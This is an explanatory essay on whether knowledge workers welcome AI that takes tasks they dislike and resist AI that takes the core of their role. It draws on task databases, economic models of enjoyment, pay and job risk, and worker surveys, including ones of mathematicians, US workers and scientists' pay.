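# Whether knowledge workers welcome AI that takes tasks they dislike and resist AI that takes the core of their role

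## The two kinds of automation and how a response to them is measured

Knowledge workers, such as programmers, translators, doctors, lawyers and scientists, work mainly with information and ideas. AI systems can now do a large and growing part of their work. Some of these tools have spread through a profession with hardly a complaint, while others have provoked strikes and open letters. A common explanation is that people welcome AI that takes over the tasks they dislike and resist AI that takes over the core of their job.

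The best-known version of this claim comes from the writer Joanna Maciejewska, in a social media post of March 2024 that Hidde de Vries, a web accessibility specialist, copied to his blog. Maciejewska wanted AI to do "my laundry and dishes" and leave her the art and writing, and complained that the technology was going the other way. But the claim is about tasks within one job, and laundry is not part of a writer's job. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) quotes a closer version from an anonymous respondent to a survey of graduate students and postdocs. The respondent thought most mathematicians would be happy with an AI that helped when they got stuck or did "busy work", but were not ready for one so much better than they are that there was no use in thinking about a problem at all.

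The claim has two parts, that workers welcome AI that takes tasks they dislike and that they resist AI that takes the core of their role, and either could be false without the other. Evidence against the first would be workers fighting to keep paperwork they hate, and evidence against the second would be workers who are content to let AI do their central task when their pay and jobs are secure. If people reacted to AI in the same way whatever task it took, the distinction between tasks would not help explain their reactions.

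Another of the mathematicians surveyed was "relatively relaxed" about AI taking over the proving of new results, because they just wanted to know the answers and pushing the frontier forward had never been the main point. One exception does not refute a claim about how people tend to react. But a defender of the claim could reply that this is not an exception, because proving theorems was never the core of that person's role. If defenders can always reply this way, the claim is true by definition. Researchers testing it therefore have to define the core of a role before they look at the reactions.

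### A job as a bundle of tasks

A task is a unit of work within a job, such as writing up a patient visit or proving a lemma (a minor result used as a step in a larger proof). The standard catalog of tasks is O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The current release of O\*NET's *Task Statements* lists 18,838 tasks, each linked to exactly one occupation. The entry for university physicists, O\*NET's *Physics Teachers, Postsecondary*, has 25 tasks, including giving lectures, grading, keeping attendance records, repairing laboratory equipment, sitting on committees, writing grant proposals and reviewing articles for journals. Only one of the 25 is conducting and publishing research. Mathematicians employed as such are a separate occupation, with only 2,400 jobs in the United States in 2024. Nine of the twelve tasks in O\*NET's *Mathematicians* describe doing mathematics,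 and the other three cover mentoring, keeping up with the field and presenting results.

Economists describe a job as a bundle of tasks and explain its boundaries by a trade-off. Dividing work among more people lets each of them specialize, but they then have to coordinate and pass on what they know. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) applies this trade-off to AI, which can change the time and effort needed to do a task or to hand it over. Job boundaries can therefore move even where AI does not fully automate any task. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, reaches the same result for AI that only reduces the context lost when work passes from one person to another.

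Whether AI can take over one task and leave the rest of a job intact depends on how closely the tasks are connected. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, in which AI either assists with one of them or does it alone while a person does the other. In a weak bundle, the task is easy to separate and the human job becomes narrower. In a strong bundle, nobody can reassign the tasks independently, so AI improves the work within the job and the person stays. A professor's attendance records, for example, are easy to separate from the rest of the job. Reading the literature before working on a problem is much harder to separate, because ideas for solving the problem often come from the reading.

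Even when AI takes over a task entirely, the rest of the job can change. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank, argues against treating a job as a checklist and crossing out the tasks AI can do. The remaining tasks may expand, and new ones may appear. Some tasks are also what the essay calls "objects of worker motivation", and a person who loses one of these may care less about the others.

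Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, observe that the internet, scientific computing and typesetting software mostly affected secondary aspects of mathematicians' work, such as communicating results, whereas modern AI can automate large portions of the creative process. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, found a similar pattern outside mathematics. Workers associated tasks with higher AI exposure more strongly with creativity, happiness and autonomy. AI exposure is the degree to which current or near-term AI could do a task or greatly speed it up.

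### The unwanted share and the core of a role

The unwanted share of a job consists of the tasks the worker would rather not do. Because this is a matter of taste, only the worker can report it. The core of a role consists of the tasks that an employer hires the worker to do, that colleagues give credit for, and that the worker defines their work by. An outsider can identify most of the core from public evidence of hiring and credit, such as job advertisements, promotion criteria and prizes, without asking anyone how they feel about AI.

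O\*NET also labels some tasks "Core", but in a different sense. The label applies to tasks that score at least 67% for relevance to the occupation and average at least 3.0 for importance. *Mathematical Science Teachers, Postsecondary*, a listing based on an earlier release, puts keeping attendance records and serving on committees among a university mathematician's core tasks and conducting research among the supplemental ones, probably because the occupation includes many people who only teach. A research university and the mathematicians it hires to prove theorems see research as the core of the job.

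How much workers like their tasks varies within a job as well as between jobs. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a nurse who rated ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests as highly purposeful and recording patients' information and vital signs as less meaningful. (Purpose and pleasure are not quite the same, since people can dislike a task they know is important.) A task that a worker dislikes can still be part of the core of the role, because liking a task and being known for it are separate properties. These combine in four ways, and the table gives an example of each from the job of an imaginary research mathematician at a university.

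| | Liked | Disliked |
|---|---|---|
| **Core** | Finding the idea that solves an open problem | Working through pages of technical lemmas on which the solution depends |
| **Peripheral** | Advising a student society | Keeping attendance records |

Another researcher would fill in the table differently. The mathematicians whom Brandenberger and colleagues surveyed had different reactions to AI's help with technical lemmas. One was glad that a lemma that used to take days now took an hour, because this left more time for organizing ideas and making them elegant. Another had spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, and then AI immediately found a much shorter one. This mathematician was upset and convinced that producing such proofs was now meaningless.

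Disliked core tasks are probably common outside universities too. Workers in the study by Ghia and colleagues rated processing loan applications and drafting legal documents among the most pointless tasks, and for some people those tasks must be nearly the whole job.

The everyday form of the claim covers only the open problem, which the researcher should want to keep, and the attendance records, which the researcher should be glad to lose. The lemmas and the student society are a more useful test because two explanations of resistance lead to different predictions about them. If people resist AI because it takes away enjoyment, the researcher will hand over the lemmas and keep the student society. If they resist because it takes away credit and standing, the researcher will keep the lemmas, however tedious, and hand over the student society.

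### Why the claim is hard to test

In most jobs, the core tasks are also the ones workers like, are paid well for and get credit for. This is because people tend to choose an occupation for its central activity, and employers pay for scarce skills. In Gans's model, changes in a job's wage follow changes in its most expert task, as long as the price of expertise stays fixed. A worker who loses the core of a role to AI may therefore lose pleasure, income and reputation together, and observers can't tell from a protest which loss provoked it.

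Workers can lose income without losing their jobs. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) use a quantitative model to show that changing the tasks in a job has large effects on earnings, which differ greatly between workers. A person may be good at the task that disappears and mediocre at those that remain. Garicano and colleagues add that labor markets "price jobs, not tasks", so the effect on pay depends on the job's whole bundle of tasks. A translator who objects to AI translation might love translating, or might expect to earn less editing machine output.

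*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford survey of 1,500 US workers, found that workers were less keen to hand a task to AI when they enjoyed it (a rank correlation of −0.28) and when they worried about losing their jobs (−0.22). Both correlations are modest and similar in size, and neither isolates a cause.

Two further motives have little to do with the kind of task. A worker may think that AI does the job badly, or may object to AI altogether because of, for example, its environmental cost or the conduct of the companies that sell it. Comparing one person's answers across several tasks helps identify the second motive, since someone who rejects AI on principle should also reject it for attendance records. Specifying in the question that the AI does the task well makes it easier to set aside the first. To test whether workers object because they fear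 losing income, the best comparison is with people whose salaries are safe. Tenured professors who object to AI proofs as strongly as postdocs do are unlikely to be thinking mainly of their pay, although they may still be thinking of their reputations or their students' prospects.

### Five measures of a response

To say that workers "welcome" or "resist" AI is to summarize some observation of them, and researchers have used at least five kinds.

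Stated preference, meaning what people say they want, is the easiest measure to collect. A survey can ask about single tasks and about AI that does not exist yet. Shao and colleagues asked workers to suppose that an AI could do a task for them completely, and to rate how much they wanted it to, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). This rating is called automation desire. Workers commit to nothing by answering, and they have to guess how losing the task would feel. The researchers acknowledge that some workers may also hide their views because they fear for their jobs or suspect surveillance.

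Job satisfaction reflects how workers judge their whole job after the tool arrives, so it can capture changes in the remaining tasks that the survey did not ask about. But satisfaction also depends on workload, pay and management, so a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of the tool's effect without a similar group that did not get the tool. People who hated the change enough to quit are missing from the later figures, which makes the tool look better than it was.

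Voluntary use shows how workers behave. If a doctor is free to type their own notes but keeps choosing an AI to write them, that choice is better evidence that they welcome the AI than a survey answer would be. Non-use is harder to interpret, because the worker may dislike the tool, may never have heard of it, or may have an employer who forbids it. Some use is also hidden. One of the young mathematicians looked forward to no longer having to use AI "shamefully" and alone, and to using it openly with colleagues.

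Collective action, such as strikes, contract demands, petitions and public declarations, is good evidence of strong feelings because people give up wages, time or goodwill to take part. The motive is hard to infer, though, because a union's demands usually mix pay with credit and control over the work, and the final contract also depends on what the employer would concede. In occupations with no union or professional body, a lack of protest may mean only that nobody was there to organize one.

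Leaving the field is the response that requires the greatest sacrifice. Few people give up years of training over a passing annoyance, so a wave of departures would be hard to dismiss. But this evidence would arrive late, and it would be hard to separate from the effects of a bad job market, since people leave when there are no jobs as well as when the work has lost its appeal. Counts of leavers also miss those who decide never to enter the field. A student who tells a survey that they will probably quit has stated a preference but not yet acted on it.

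### Use under competitive pressure

Voluntary use is the most likely of the five measures to mislead, because it is evidence that people welcome AI only when they could choose not to use it without being worse off. Klowden and Tao describe AI adoption as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which competition pushes people and organizations to take up the tools before they have weighed the benefits and drawbacks.

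Suppose two postdocs are competing for one position, and both would rather do mathematics without AI. The outcomes for each are scored from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). If neither uses AI, they compete on equal terms and enjoy their work, so each scores 3. If only one uses it, that one publishes more and gets the position, scoring 4, while the other scores 1. If both use it, their chances are equal again but the work is less enjoyable, so each scores 2. Each postdoc therefore does better by using AI, whether or not the other does. Both end up using it and scoring 2, when they could have scored 3 without it, and a count of users would show full adoption even though both wish the tool did not exist.

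One respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues would "strongly prefer to never use AI in math" but felt pressure to use it so as not to be left behind. Paying for AI is also ambiguous evidence of welcoming it, since an enthusiast and a frightened job applicant would both do so. Of the respondents who said how they paid for an AI subscription, 62% paid at least partly out of their own pockets.

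Pressure does not prove dislike either, since many people like tools they have to use. It is better to ask whether a person would support a rule limiting everyone's use, because under such a rule nobody would fall behind by abstaining. The reluctant mathematician said, without being asked, that they would strictly follow norms agreed across the field, and would perhaps use AI even less than those norms allowed.

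## A simple model of what a worker gains or loses when a task goes

When AI takes over a task, it can change how much a worker enjoys the week, how much they earn and how secure their job is. A worker may gain in some of these ways and lose in others, so it helps to put them all on one scale.

### The value of a job

Standard economic theory, as Jacobs (2026) points out in *What is Work For?*, treats work purely as a cost that people bear for the sake of pay. The model here also allows for people who like what they do. The weekly value of a job (V) is its pay (P) plus, for every task, the hours the worker spends on it (h) times their enjoyment per hour (e):

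V = P + h₁e₁ + h₂e₂ + … + hₙeₙ

Measuring enjoyment in dollars lets us add it to pay. A task's enjoyment is $30 an hour if the worker would give up $30 to spend an hour on it instead of on something they neither like nor dislike. If they would want an extra $10 an hour to do it, its enjoyment is −$10 an hour. Enjoyment here includes a sense of purpose, so an unpleasant task can have a positive value.

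Suh and Oh (2026) use a similar model in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. In their model, a worker's welfare depends on consumption, leisure and the hours spent on each task, weighted by how fulfilling the task is. AI that takes over drudgery can raise welfare even if the worker produces no more than before. AI that takes over fulfilling work brings a smaller benefit, because the worker then spends more time on the remaining tasks.

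Suh and Oh, economists at the Bank of Korea, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in 2025. Among those who used AI, each 1% of working time saved was associated with a rise of 0.039 points in job satisfaction, on a scale from −5 to 5, with the change in output held constant. The average user saved 3.8% of their working time, which corresponds to only about 0.15 points. The workers estimated both the time saved and the change in satisfaction themselves, so AI enthusiasts may have overstated both.

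### Four effects of removing a task

Suppose AI takes over a task that fills h hours a week and gives the worker an enjoyment of e per hour. The worker loses h × e, which is a gain if e is negative. The freed hours go to something else, with an enjoyment of r per hour, and this adds h × r. Pay may also change, by ΔP. Together these effects change the weekly value of the job by

h(r − e) + ΔP

The worker gets this only if they keep the job. If AI raises the probability of losing it by Δq, and losing it would cost the worker L, the expected cost is Δq × L. Over a working year of 48 weeks, the total change is

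48 × [h(r − e) + ΔP] − Δq × L

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, with 16 hours of administration valued at −$10 an hour and 24 hours on a research problem valued at $30 an hour. The administration subtracts $160 a week and the research problem adds $720, so the job is worth $560 a week more to the researcher than its pay. The table shows three things that could happen if pay and job security stay the same.

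| What AI takes and what fills the hours | Effect of losing the task | Effect of the new use of the hours | Weekly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration, replaced by work on the problem | +$160 | +$480 | +$640 |
| Administration, replaced by similar administration | +$160 | −$160 | $0 |
| The problem, replaced by checking AI output at $2 an hour | −$720 | +$48 | −$672 |

In the first two rows, AI takes the same disliked task, but the researcher gains only if the freed hours go to something better. In the third row, the researcher's pay is unchanged, but the job is now worth $112 a week less than its pay because checking AI output does not make up for the administration. The replacement task could be more pleasant. For a mathematician, it might be proof digestion, which means helping a community understand a proof, and some people enjoy that.

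The example assumes that the fortieth hour on the problem is as enjoyable as the first. If the extra 16 hours were worth only $10 each, the gain in the first row would fall to $320. The example also assumes that the AI needs no supervision, whereas Suh and Oh's model includes the time people spend prompting and checking. If the researcher spent 4 of the 16 hours checking the AI's paperwork at −$10 an hour, the gain would be $480.

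The model also assumes that workers' enjoyment of their remaining tasks stays fixed, but AI can change it without taking over any tasks. If the researcher kept working on the problem but learned that an AI could solve it overnight, their enjoyment might fall from $30 to $10 an hour. That would be a loss of $480 a week, even though their tasks and hours hadn't changed.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares job satisfaction and meaning with exposure to automation across occupations. In data from 2013, the most automatable jobs had lower satisfaction and meaning. In data from 2023, this relationship had disappeared, because generative AI could also do much of the work in satisfying jobs. These are averages for whole jobs, so they do not show which tasks within a job AI would take, but they suggest that losses like the one in the third row are a greater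 risk than they were with earlier technology.

### Fear of losing the job

The researcher who hands over administration and works on the problem instead gains $640 a week, or $30,720 a year. If losing the post would cost the researcher $200,000, one year's gain offsets an increase of about 15 percentage points in the risk of losing it. If the researcher expects the new arrangement to last three years, the gain is three times as large and offsets an increase of about 46 points.

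An AI that takes over paperwork could endanger a researcher's job. Suppose a laboratory employs five such researchers, who together spend 120 hours a week on research. Once AI does the administration, three researchers working 40 hours each can do the same amount. If the laboratory wants no more research than before, it can dismiss two of the five, so each faces a 40% risk of losing the post. The expected cost is $80,000, far more than the year's gain, so all five might oppose the AI even though it does only the tasks they hate.

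Job-loss risk is therefore a rival explanation for resistance. If it is the main cause, workers should resist AI whenever it lets an employer need fewer people, whether or not they like the task. When AI takes the core of a role, both fear of losing the job and loss of enjoyment predict resistance. For the researcher who loses the problem, the lost enjoyment is valued at $32,256 a year, and a 10-percentage-point rise in the risk of losing the job would add $20,000.

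One way to separate the two is to ask people how they would feel about losing their job if their income were safe. Jacobs, a researcher at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, did this in a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India in the summer of 2026. In his model, the guaranteed income that would persuade a person to leave a job equals their salary plus a premium. The premium is the value of the meaning, companionship and status they get from the job, minus the value of what they would have of these without it. It is negative for someone who would be better off without the job if their income were safe.

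Most workers would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary. If they resist AI that threatens their job, the most likely reason is lost income. But 20% would stay even if offered 120% of their salary, so no ordinary income replacement would compensate them for losing it. This share was nearly one in four among workers Jacobs classified as intrinsically motivated, meaning they rated purpose, learning and contributing to society above pay, company and status. It was similar across income groups and only slightly higher among white-collar workers (21%) than blue-collar workers (17%).

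People who care about their work might still accept the money, because a guaranteed income is safer than a salary and leaves them free to do something else. Status-driven workers would leave for less than workers motivated mainly by pay, and 55% of them said they would then pursue other formal work, such as starting a business. Also, the survey asked about leaving a whole job rather than losing some of its tasks. A researcher might gladly leave for a full guaranteed income but hate to stay at the same salary with only administration and checking left to do.

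### What happens to pay

In Gans's model, a job's wage depends on its most expert task. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, develop a related idea and test it on US data from 1980 to 2018. They assume that workers can do any task up to their own level of expertise and none above it, and that everyone in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines cannot. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who is qualified. When a machine takes over the hardest task, less expert people can enter the occupation, and wages fall. When it takes over easier tasks, the people who remain spend more time on scarce skills, so wages rise but fewer people are qualified.

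Two groups of clerks illustrate the difference. Computers took over much of accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them with problems that needed specialized knowledge. Typical pay for bookkeepers and accounting clerks rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour after inflation, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. For stock and inventory clerks, computers took over relatively expert tasks, such as flagging items that were below a government support price, and left them with counting and stocking. Their typical pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

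To test the idea on more occupations, Autor and Thompson measured the expertise in each task by scoring the words in its official description. They reasoned that specialists develop their own words for things they discuss often. A word counts as expert if it is rare in ordinary texts and appears mostly in one field. "Elasticity" counts because it appears mostly in economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but people use it in many fields, so it doesn't count. A task's score is the average for its words, and an occupation's score is the average for its tasks.

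This method is sometimes wrong. "Mop" looks like an expert word because few texts mention mops, so Autor and Thompson adjusted the scores with a list of 3,000 words that fourth graders know. Executives still score too low, because their task descriptions consist of vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". But overall the scores predict wages well, even among occupations with similar levels of education.

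Autor and Thompson then compared the tasks of 303 occupations in a 1977 government dictionary with those in O\*NET in 2018, using a language model to help match descriptions that worded the same task differently. The tasks that had disappeared included an expert one for dispatchers, rerouting telegraph and submarine cable circuits, and a simple one for proofreaders, placing the proof and the copy side by side.

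An occupation whose expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation had about 1.8% higher wages and 5% lower employment than it would otherwise have had. The wage pattern also held for removed tasks alone. Removing simple tasks went with higher wages, and removing expert ones with lower wages. Separately, a 10% increase in the number of tasks predicted about 3.3% higher wages and 14% higher employment.

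Tasks can disappear for reasons other than automation, so Autor and Thompson also predicted each occupation's change in expertise from the routine tasks it had in 1977, the kind computers could take over. Wages fell in occupations where the routine tasks were the expert ones and rose where they were the simple ones.

These results give workers a financial reason to welcome AI that takes the easy parts of a job and to resist AI that takes the hard parts. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, apply the same reasoning to AI. But pay and employment moved in opposite directions, which complicates the popular claim. AI that takes over a researcher's paperwork may raise pay but reduce the number of posts, while AI that takes over the research may lower pay but let more people enter the occupation. Employment can also fall without dismissals, if fewer people enter an occupation.

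How much pay any one person loses is also uncertain. Average wages in an occupation can fall because employers pay existing workers less or because less expert newcomers earn less, and Autor and Thompson could not reliably separate the two. Their model assumes that some tasks always remain for people and that demand for an occupation's output grows strongly when that output becomes cheaper. Neither assumption fits telephone operators, one of four occupations whose employment collapsed. If AI did almost everything in the researcher's job, the researcher would have more reason to fear ending up like the operators than like the inventory clerks.

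Suppose the researcher earns $2,000 a week and losing the problem cuts their pay by 13%, the same proportion as for the inventory clerks. This $260 cut brings the total weekly loss to $932. Most of that is still lost enjoyment, but only because the researcher in this example values the problem at $30 an hour. One who valued it at $5 an hour would lose $72 of enjoyment and $260 of pay.

### Scientists who accept lower pay

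People put a price on enjoyment whenever they choose a pleasant job over a better-paid one. If another post had the same administration but 24 hours of neutral work instead of the problem, it would have to pay at least $720 a week more, or $34,560 over 48 weeks, for the researcher to switch. Differences in pay between jobs should therefore reflect how much people value the work itself.

Comparing average pay can hide what scientists give up for freedom, because the most able may get both the best pay and the most freedom. Suppose an able biologist has two job offers at $100,000 that let her pursue and publish her own research, and one at $110,000 that does not. A less able biologist has one offer at $70,000 with this freedom and two at $80,000 without it. The offers with freedom and the offers without it both average $90,000, so freedom seems to cost nothing, even though each biologist would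 have to give up $10,000 for it.

Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, solved this problem by collecting the job offers that postdoctoral biologists had received before they accepted a post. Many had more than one offer, so he could hold ability constant by comparing the salaries that different employers offered the same person. Employers who allowed more science offered lower salaries. The result held when he left out academic jobs, which might have paid less for other reasons, but it depended on comparing offers to the same person.

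A biologist who takes the $100,000 offer over the $110,000 one gives up $10,000 a year to do science. If AI then does the science and the salary stays the same, the biologist still earns $10,000 less but no longer gets to do the work. The loss could be much greater than $10,000, since a person who values the work at $30,000 a year would have made the same choice. People who choose research despite lower pay also tend to value it most, so a survey of workers in general would understate how much they lose.

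In time, employers might have to raise salaries, because they could no longer attract scientists with the promise of interesting work. Autor and Thompson's results suggest downward pressure on salaries if the remaining work needs less expertise. It is not obvious which effect would be larger.

Stern's biologists may have accepted lower pay partly for the sake of their careers as well as for enjoyment, because publishing builds a reputation and helps a scientist get a later job. AI that did the research would threaten that career benefit too, but a scientist who cared only about the career might be satisfied if institutions found another way to give credit. Stern's evidence covers one field and predates AI that could do much of a scientist's work.

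### Why dislike does not settle the matter

If pay and job security stay the same, a worker gains from losing a task whenever r is greater than e, meaning the new use of the hours is better than the old one. The worker can therefore gain or lose whether they like the task (e above zero) or dislike it (e below zero).

A person can therefore welcome the loss of a task they like. Suppose the researcher spends three hours a week advising a student society and values this at $5 an hour. If AI took over the advising and those hours went to the research problem, the researcher would gain $75 a week. In a survey, the researcher might truthfully call the advising pleasant and still want AI to do it.

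A person can also oppose losing a task they dislike, even if they are sure AI would do it well. Suppose another mathematician spends ten hours a week on technical lemmas, at −$5 an hour. If AI proves the lemmas and a department head fills the time with committee work at −$10 an hour, the mathematician loses $50 a week. If the hours go to finding ideas at $30 an hour instead, the mathematician gains $350 a week, but a weekly pay cut of $400 would outweigh that. Such a cut is possible if the mathematician's salary was high because of their skill with technical arguments.

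The model also leaves out the value of what AI produces. The mathematician who mostly wanted to know the answers would lose the work of finding a proof but benefit from reading the AI's. Suppose such a mathematician values the enjoyment of working on a problem at $30 an hour and would otherwise have spent another year on it. Checking AI output instead would leave them $32,256 worse off over that year. If having the answer now is worth $40,000 to them, they come out $7,744 ahead, even though AI has taken the part of the job they liked best.

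## Which tasks workers say they want AI to take

The model used invented values for the researchers' and mathematicians' enjoyment, pay and risk, but surveys can show what real workers want. In *Automation from the Worker's Perspective*, Armstrong, Chen and colleagues (2024) hypothesized that workers would favor technology that helps with "frustrating, hard-to-do tasks" and would be less favorable to technology that takes over tasks "core to their jobs".

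The polling company Ipsos put the researchers' questions to more than 9,000 workers in nine countries in January 2024, with sponsorship from Amazon. The questions were about automation in general, not particular tasks, so the researchers could only test their hypotheses indirectly. For the first, they checked whether workers thought automation was good for their safety, comfort and autonomy. In all nine countries, more workers thought it was good than bad. For the second, they used views about job security. Pessimists outnumbered optimists only in the United States, by 5 percentage points, and the researchers called the evidence mixed. But job security is a poor stand-in for the core of a role, since people can lose their jobs even to AI that only does paperwork.

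Workers who often solved complex problems were more positive about automation than other workers. They may have expected AI to help them rather than replace them, because in January 2024 it could do much less of that work than it can now. The finding therefore may not contradict the claim that workers resist AI that takes the core of their role, even though problem-solving is probably the core of many of these workers' jobs.

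Armstrong and colleagues also ran an experiment in which workers read about an imaginary technology called Alpha. Some workers learned that they would have a say in how their employer used it, and others learned that they would get a bonus if it made them more productive. The offer of a bonus raised workers' ratings of Alpha's effect on their jobs by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, but the offer of a say did not raise them.

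### What 1,500 workers wanted

The Stanford survey by Shao and colleagues is a better test because workers rated only tasks from their own jobs that they had done before. The survey ran from January to May 2025 and covered 844 computer-based tasks from O\*NET across 104 occupations.

For every task, workers first said how worried they would be about losing their job if an AI could do the task completely. Then they said how much they enjoyed the task, leaving salary aside, and after that they rated their automation desire. The researchers chose this order so that people would think before answering, but it may have influenced the answers. Someone who has just said that they love designing layouts might feel inconsistent asking for an AI to do it. This would make the link between enjoyment and automation desire look stronger than it is.

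Workers' average desire for automation was above 3 ("moderately") for 46.1% of the tasks. Few tasks drew strong agreement for or against automation, with 7.1% averaging 4 or more and 6.2% averaging 2 or less.

Workers who rated the same task often disagreed. In a statistical model that accounted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes to AI, differences between tasks explained only about 5% of the remaining variation in how much workers wanted a task automated. A list of tasks that workers want to automate is therefore a poor guide to what any one worker wants. This disagreement doesn't count against the popular claim, because workers differ in which parts of their job they dislike, so a good test of the claim should compare how the same person rates the tasks they like and the tasks they dislike.

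Workers who rated a task 3 or higher could choose several reasons for wanting it automated from a list. The most common, chosen in 69.4% of these responses, was that automation would free up time for higher-value work. This reason concerns what would replace the task (r in the model). Workers called the task repetitive or tedious in 46.6% of responses and stressful or mentally draining in 25.5%.

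The table shows some of the tasks with the highest and lowest averages.

| Occupation | Task | Average automation desire |
|---|---|---|
| Tax preparers | Scheduling appointments with clients | 5.00 |
| Statisticians | Reporting results in graphs, charts and tables | 4.50 |
| Logistics analysts | Using analytic methods to understand or predict logistics operations | 4.33 |
| Computer and information research scientists | Preparing and monitoring budgets | 4.17 |
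| Graphic designers | Creating designs and sample layouts | 1.78 |
| Accountants and auditors | Preparing and analyzing accounting records | 1.75 |
| Editors | Writing stories, articles and newsletters | 1.60 |
| Logistics analysts | Contacting vendors about available materials | 1.50 |

Most of these preferences fit the claim that workers welcome AI for tasks they dislike and resist it for the core of their role. Scientists would hand budgeting to AI, and designers want to keep designing. But the logistics analysts want AI to do the analysis, which is presumably the core of their job, and want to keep contacting vendors themselves. They may prefer talking to people. The averages are rough, though, because the survey had only about eight ratings per task and included just 11 logistics analysts.

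Resistance was strongest in arts, design and media, where only 17.1% of tasks had an average rating above 3. One art director wanted AI to make the workflow less "repetitive and tedious" but added, "No content creation." This closely matches the popular claim that workers welcome AI for tasks they dislike and resist it for the core of their role. Another art director would never use AI to replace artists. They would not let it brainstorm either, but they said this was because AI was bad at it, so that objection could disappear as AI improves.

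When workers in the survey described how they imagined using AI, 28.0% expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45.0% did not trust AI to be accurate, capable or reliable, 23.0% feared losing their jobs, and 16.3% thought AI lacked human qualities. Doubts about quality should have less effect on automation desire, because workers rated it on the assumption that the AI could do the task completely. But workers who have seen AI make mistakes may find that hard to imagine.

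Shao and colleagues also asked how closely each task related to the worker's core skills or unique strengths. Comparing these answers with workers' desire for automation would test more directly whether people resist AI that takes the core of their role, but the correlations in the paper's main results are for enjoyment and fear of job loss.

### How much human involvement workers expect

Workers may want AI to help with a task without wanting to hand it over. To measure this, Shao and colleagues created the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels:

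- H1: the AI does the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the AI needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
- H3: the AI and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the AI needs human input to complete the task successfully.
- H5: the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Workers in 47 of the 104 occupations chose H3 most often. Editing was the only occupation in which workers mostly chose H5. The researchers also asked 52 AI experts to rate the same tasks. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts on 47.5% of tasks, the same level on 26.9%, and a lower level on the rest.

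Shao and colleagues interpret the workers' ratings as the level of involvement workers want. But workers were rating how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". Someone could believe that an AI would need constant help with their expense reports and wish that it didn't. The gap between workers' and experts' ratings may therefore reflect disagreement about what AI can do, as well as workers' desire to stay involved.

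The experts, whose ratings also date from early 2025, mostly placed the tasks of computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents at H1, and those of mathematicians and aerospace engineers at H5. At the time, one mathematician in the survey called AI "useless at this moment". In 2026, one of the young mathematicians quoted earlier said AI had cut the work on a lemma from days to an hour.

### Pointless tasks

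Ghia and colleagues studied how automation desire changes with how pointless a task seems. They based their measure on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", which even the people doing them consider worthless. Workers rated their agreement with five statements about each task:

- The task feels pointless.
- Nothing important would change if the worker stopped doing it.
- It does not contribute to the organization's goals.
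- The worker would be embarrassed to explain it to someone outside their field.
- The worker does it only to satisfy bureaucracy or for appearances.

Answers to the five statements were similar enough for the researchers to combine them into one score. They collected 620 ratings from 202 US workers, who each rated about three of 171 tasks. When a task's pointlessness score was one standard deviation higher, workers' desire to automate it was 0.39 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.48).

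This supports the first part of the claim, but the effect is moderate. If the relationship is linear, moving a worker from wanting automation "moderately" to wanting it "a lot" would take an increase of about 2.6 standard deviations. Workers who are fed up with their whole job may also have contributed to the result by calling every task pointless and wanting AI to do all of it.

Workers also thought AI would need less human help with pointless tasks. They wanted AI for these tasks to be fast, simple and decisive, and cared less about whether it could explain itself. This makes sense if they mainly want to be rid of the task.

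However, tasks that people dislike but know to be important, such as the technical lemmas in a proof, would score low on pointlessness. The study is therefore better evidence about busywork than about core tasks that workers dislike.

### What workers want and what AI can do

AI will not necessarily take the tasks that workers want to hand over. Shao and colleagues compared how much workers wanted each task automated with AI experts' ratings of whether current systems could do it, and divided the tasks into four zones.

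| | High automation desire | Low automation desire |
|---|---|---|
| **High AI capability** | "Green light": 43.1% of tasks | "Red light": 31.6% |
| **Low AI capability** | "R&D opportunity": 12.7% | "Low priority": 12.6% |

The high-desire zones contain 55.8% of tasks, more than the 46.1% that averaged above 3, so the researchers must have used a lower cut-off for the zones. Workers wanted to hand over 58% of the tasks that AI could do and 50% of those it could not. Their wish to hand over a task was therefore only weakly related to whether AI could do it, with a rank correlation of 0.17.

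These figures also suggest that if AI became able to do every task in the survey and workers' wishes stayed the same, the red-light zone, which covers tasks AI can do but workers don't want automated, would grow from 31.6% of tasks to 44.2%. AI would also be able to do more of the tasks workers do want automated.

The researchers then used a language model to match the tasks with companies backed by Y Combinator, a US startup investor. Of these matches, 41.0% were with tasks in the two low-desire zones, which Shao and colleagues call a critical mismatch. But those zones contain 44.2% of all the tasks, so choosing tasks at random would have produced about the same share. The startups seem to have been indifferent to workers' wishes rather than opposed to them.

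Ranjit and colleagues suggest a worse mismatch, in which AI is more likely to affect the tasks people enjoy. Their paper and the one by Ghia and colleagues have two authors in common and report the same numbers of workers (202) and tasks (171). The two papers almost certainly use the same survey, so they are not independent evidence.

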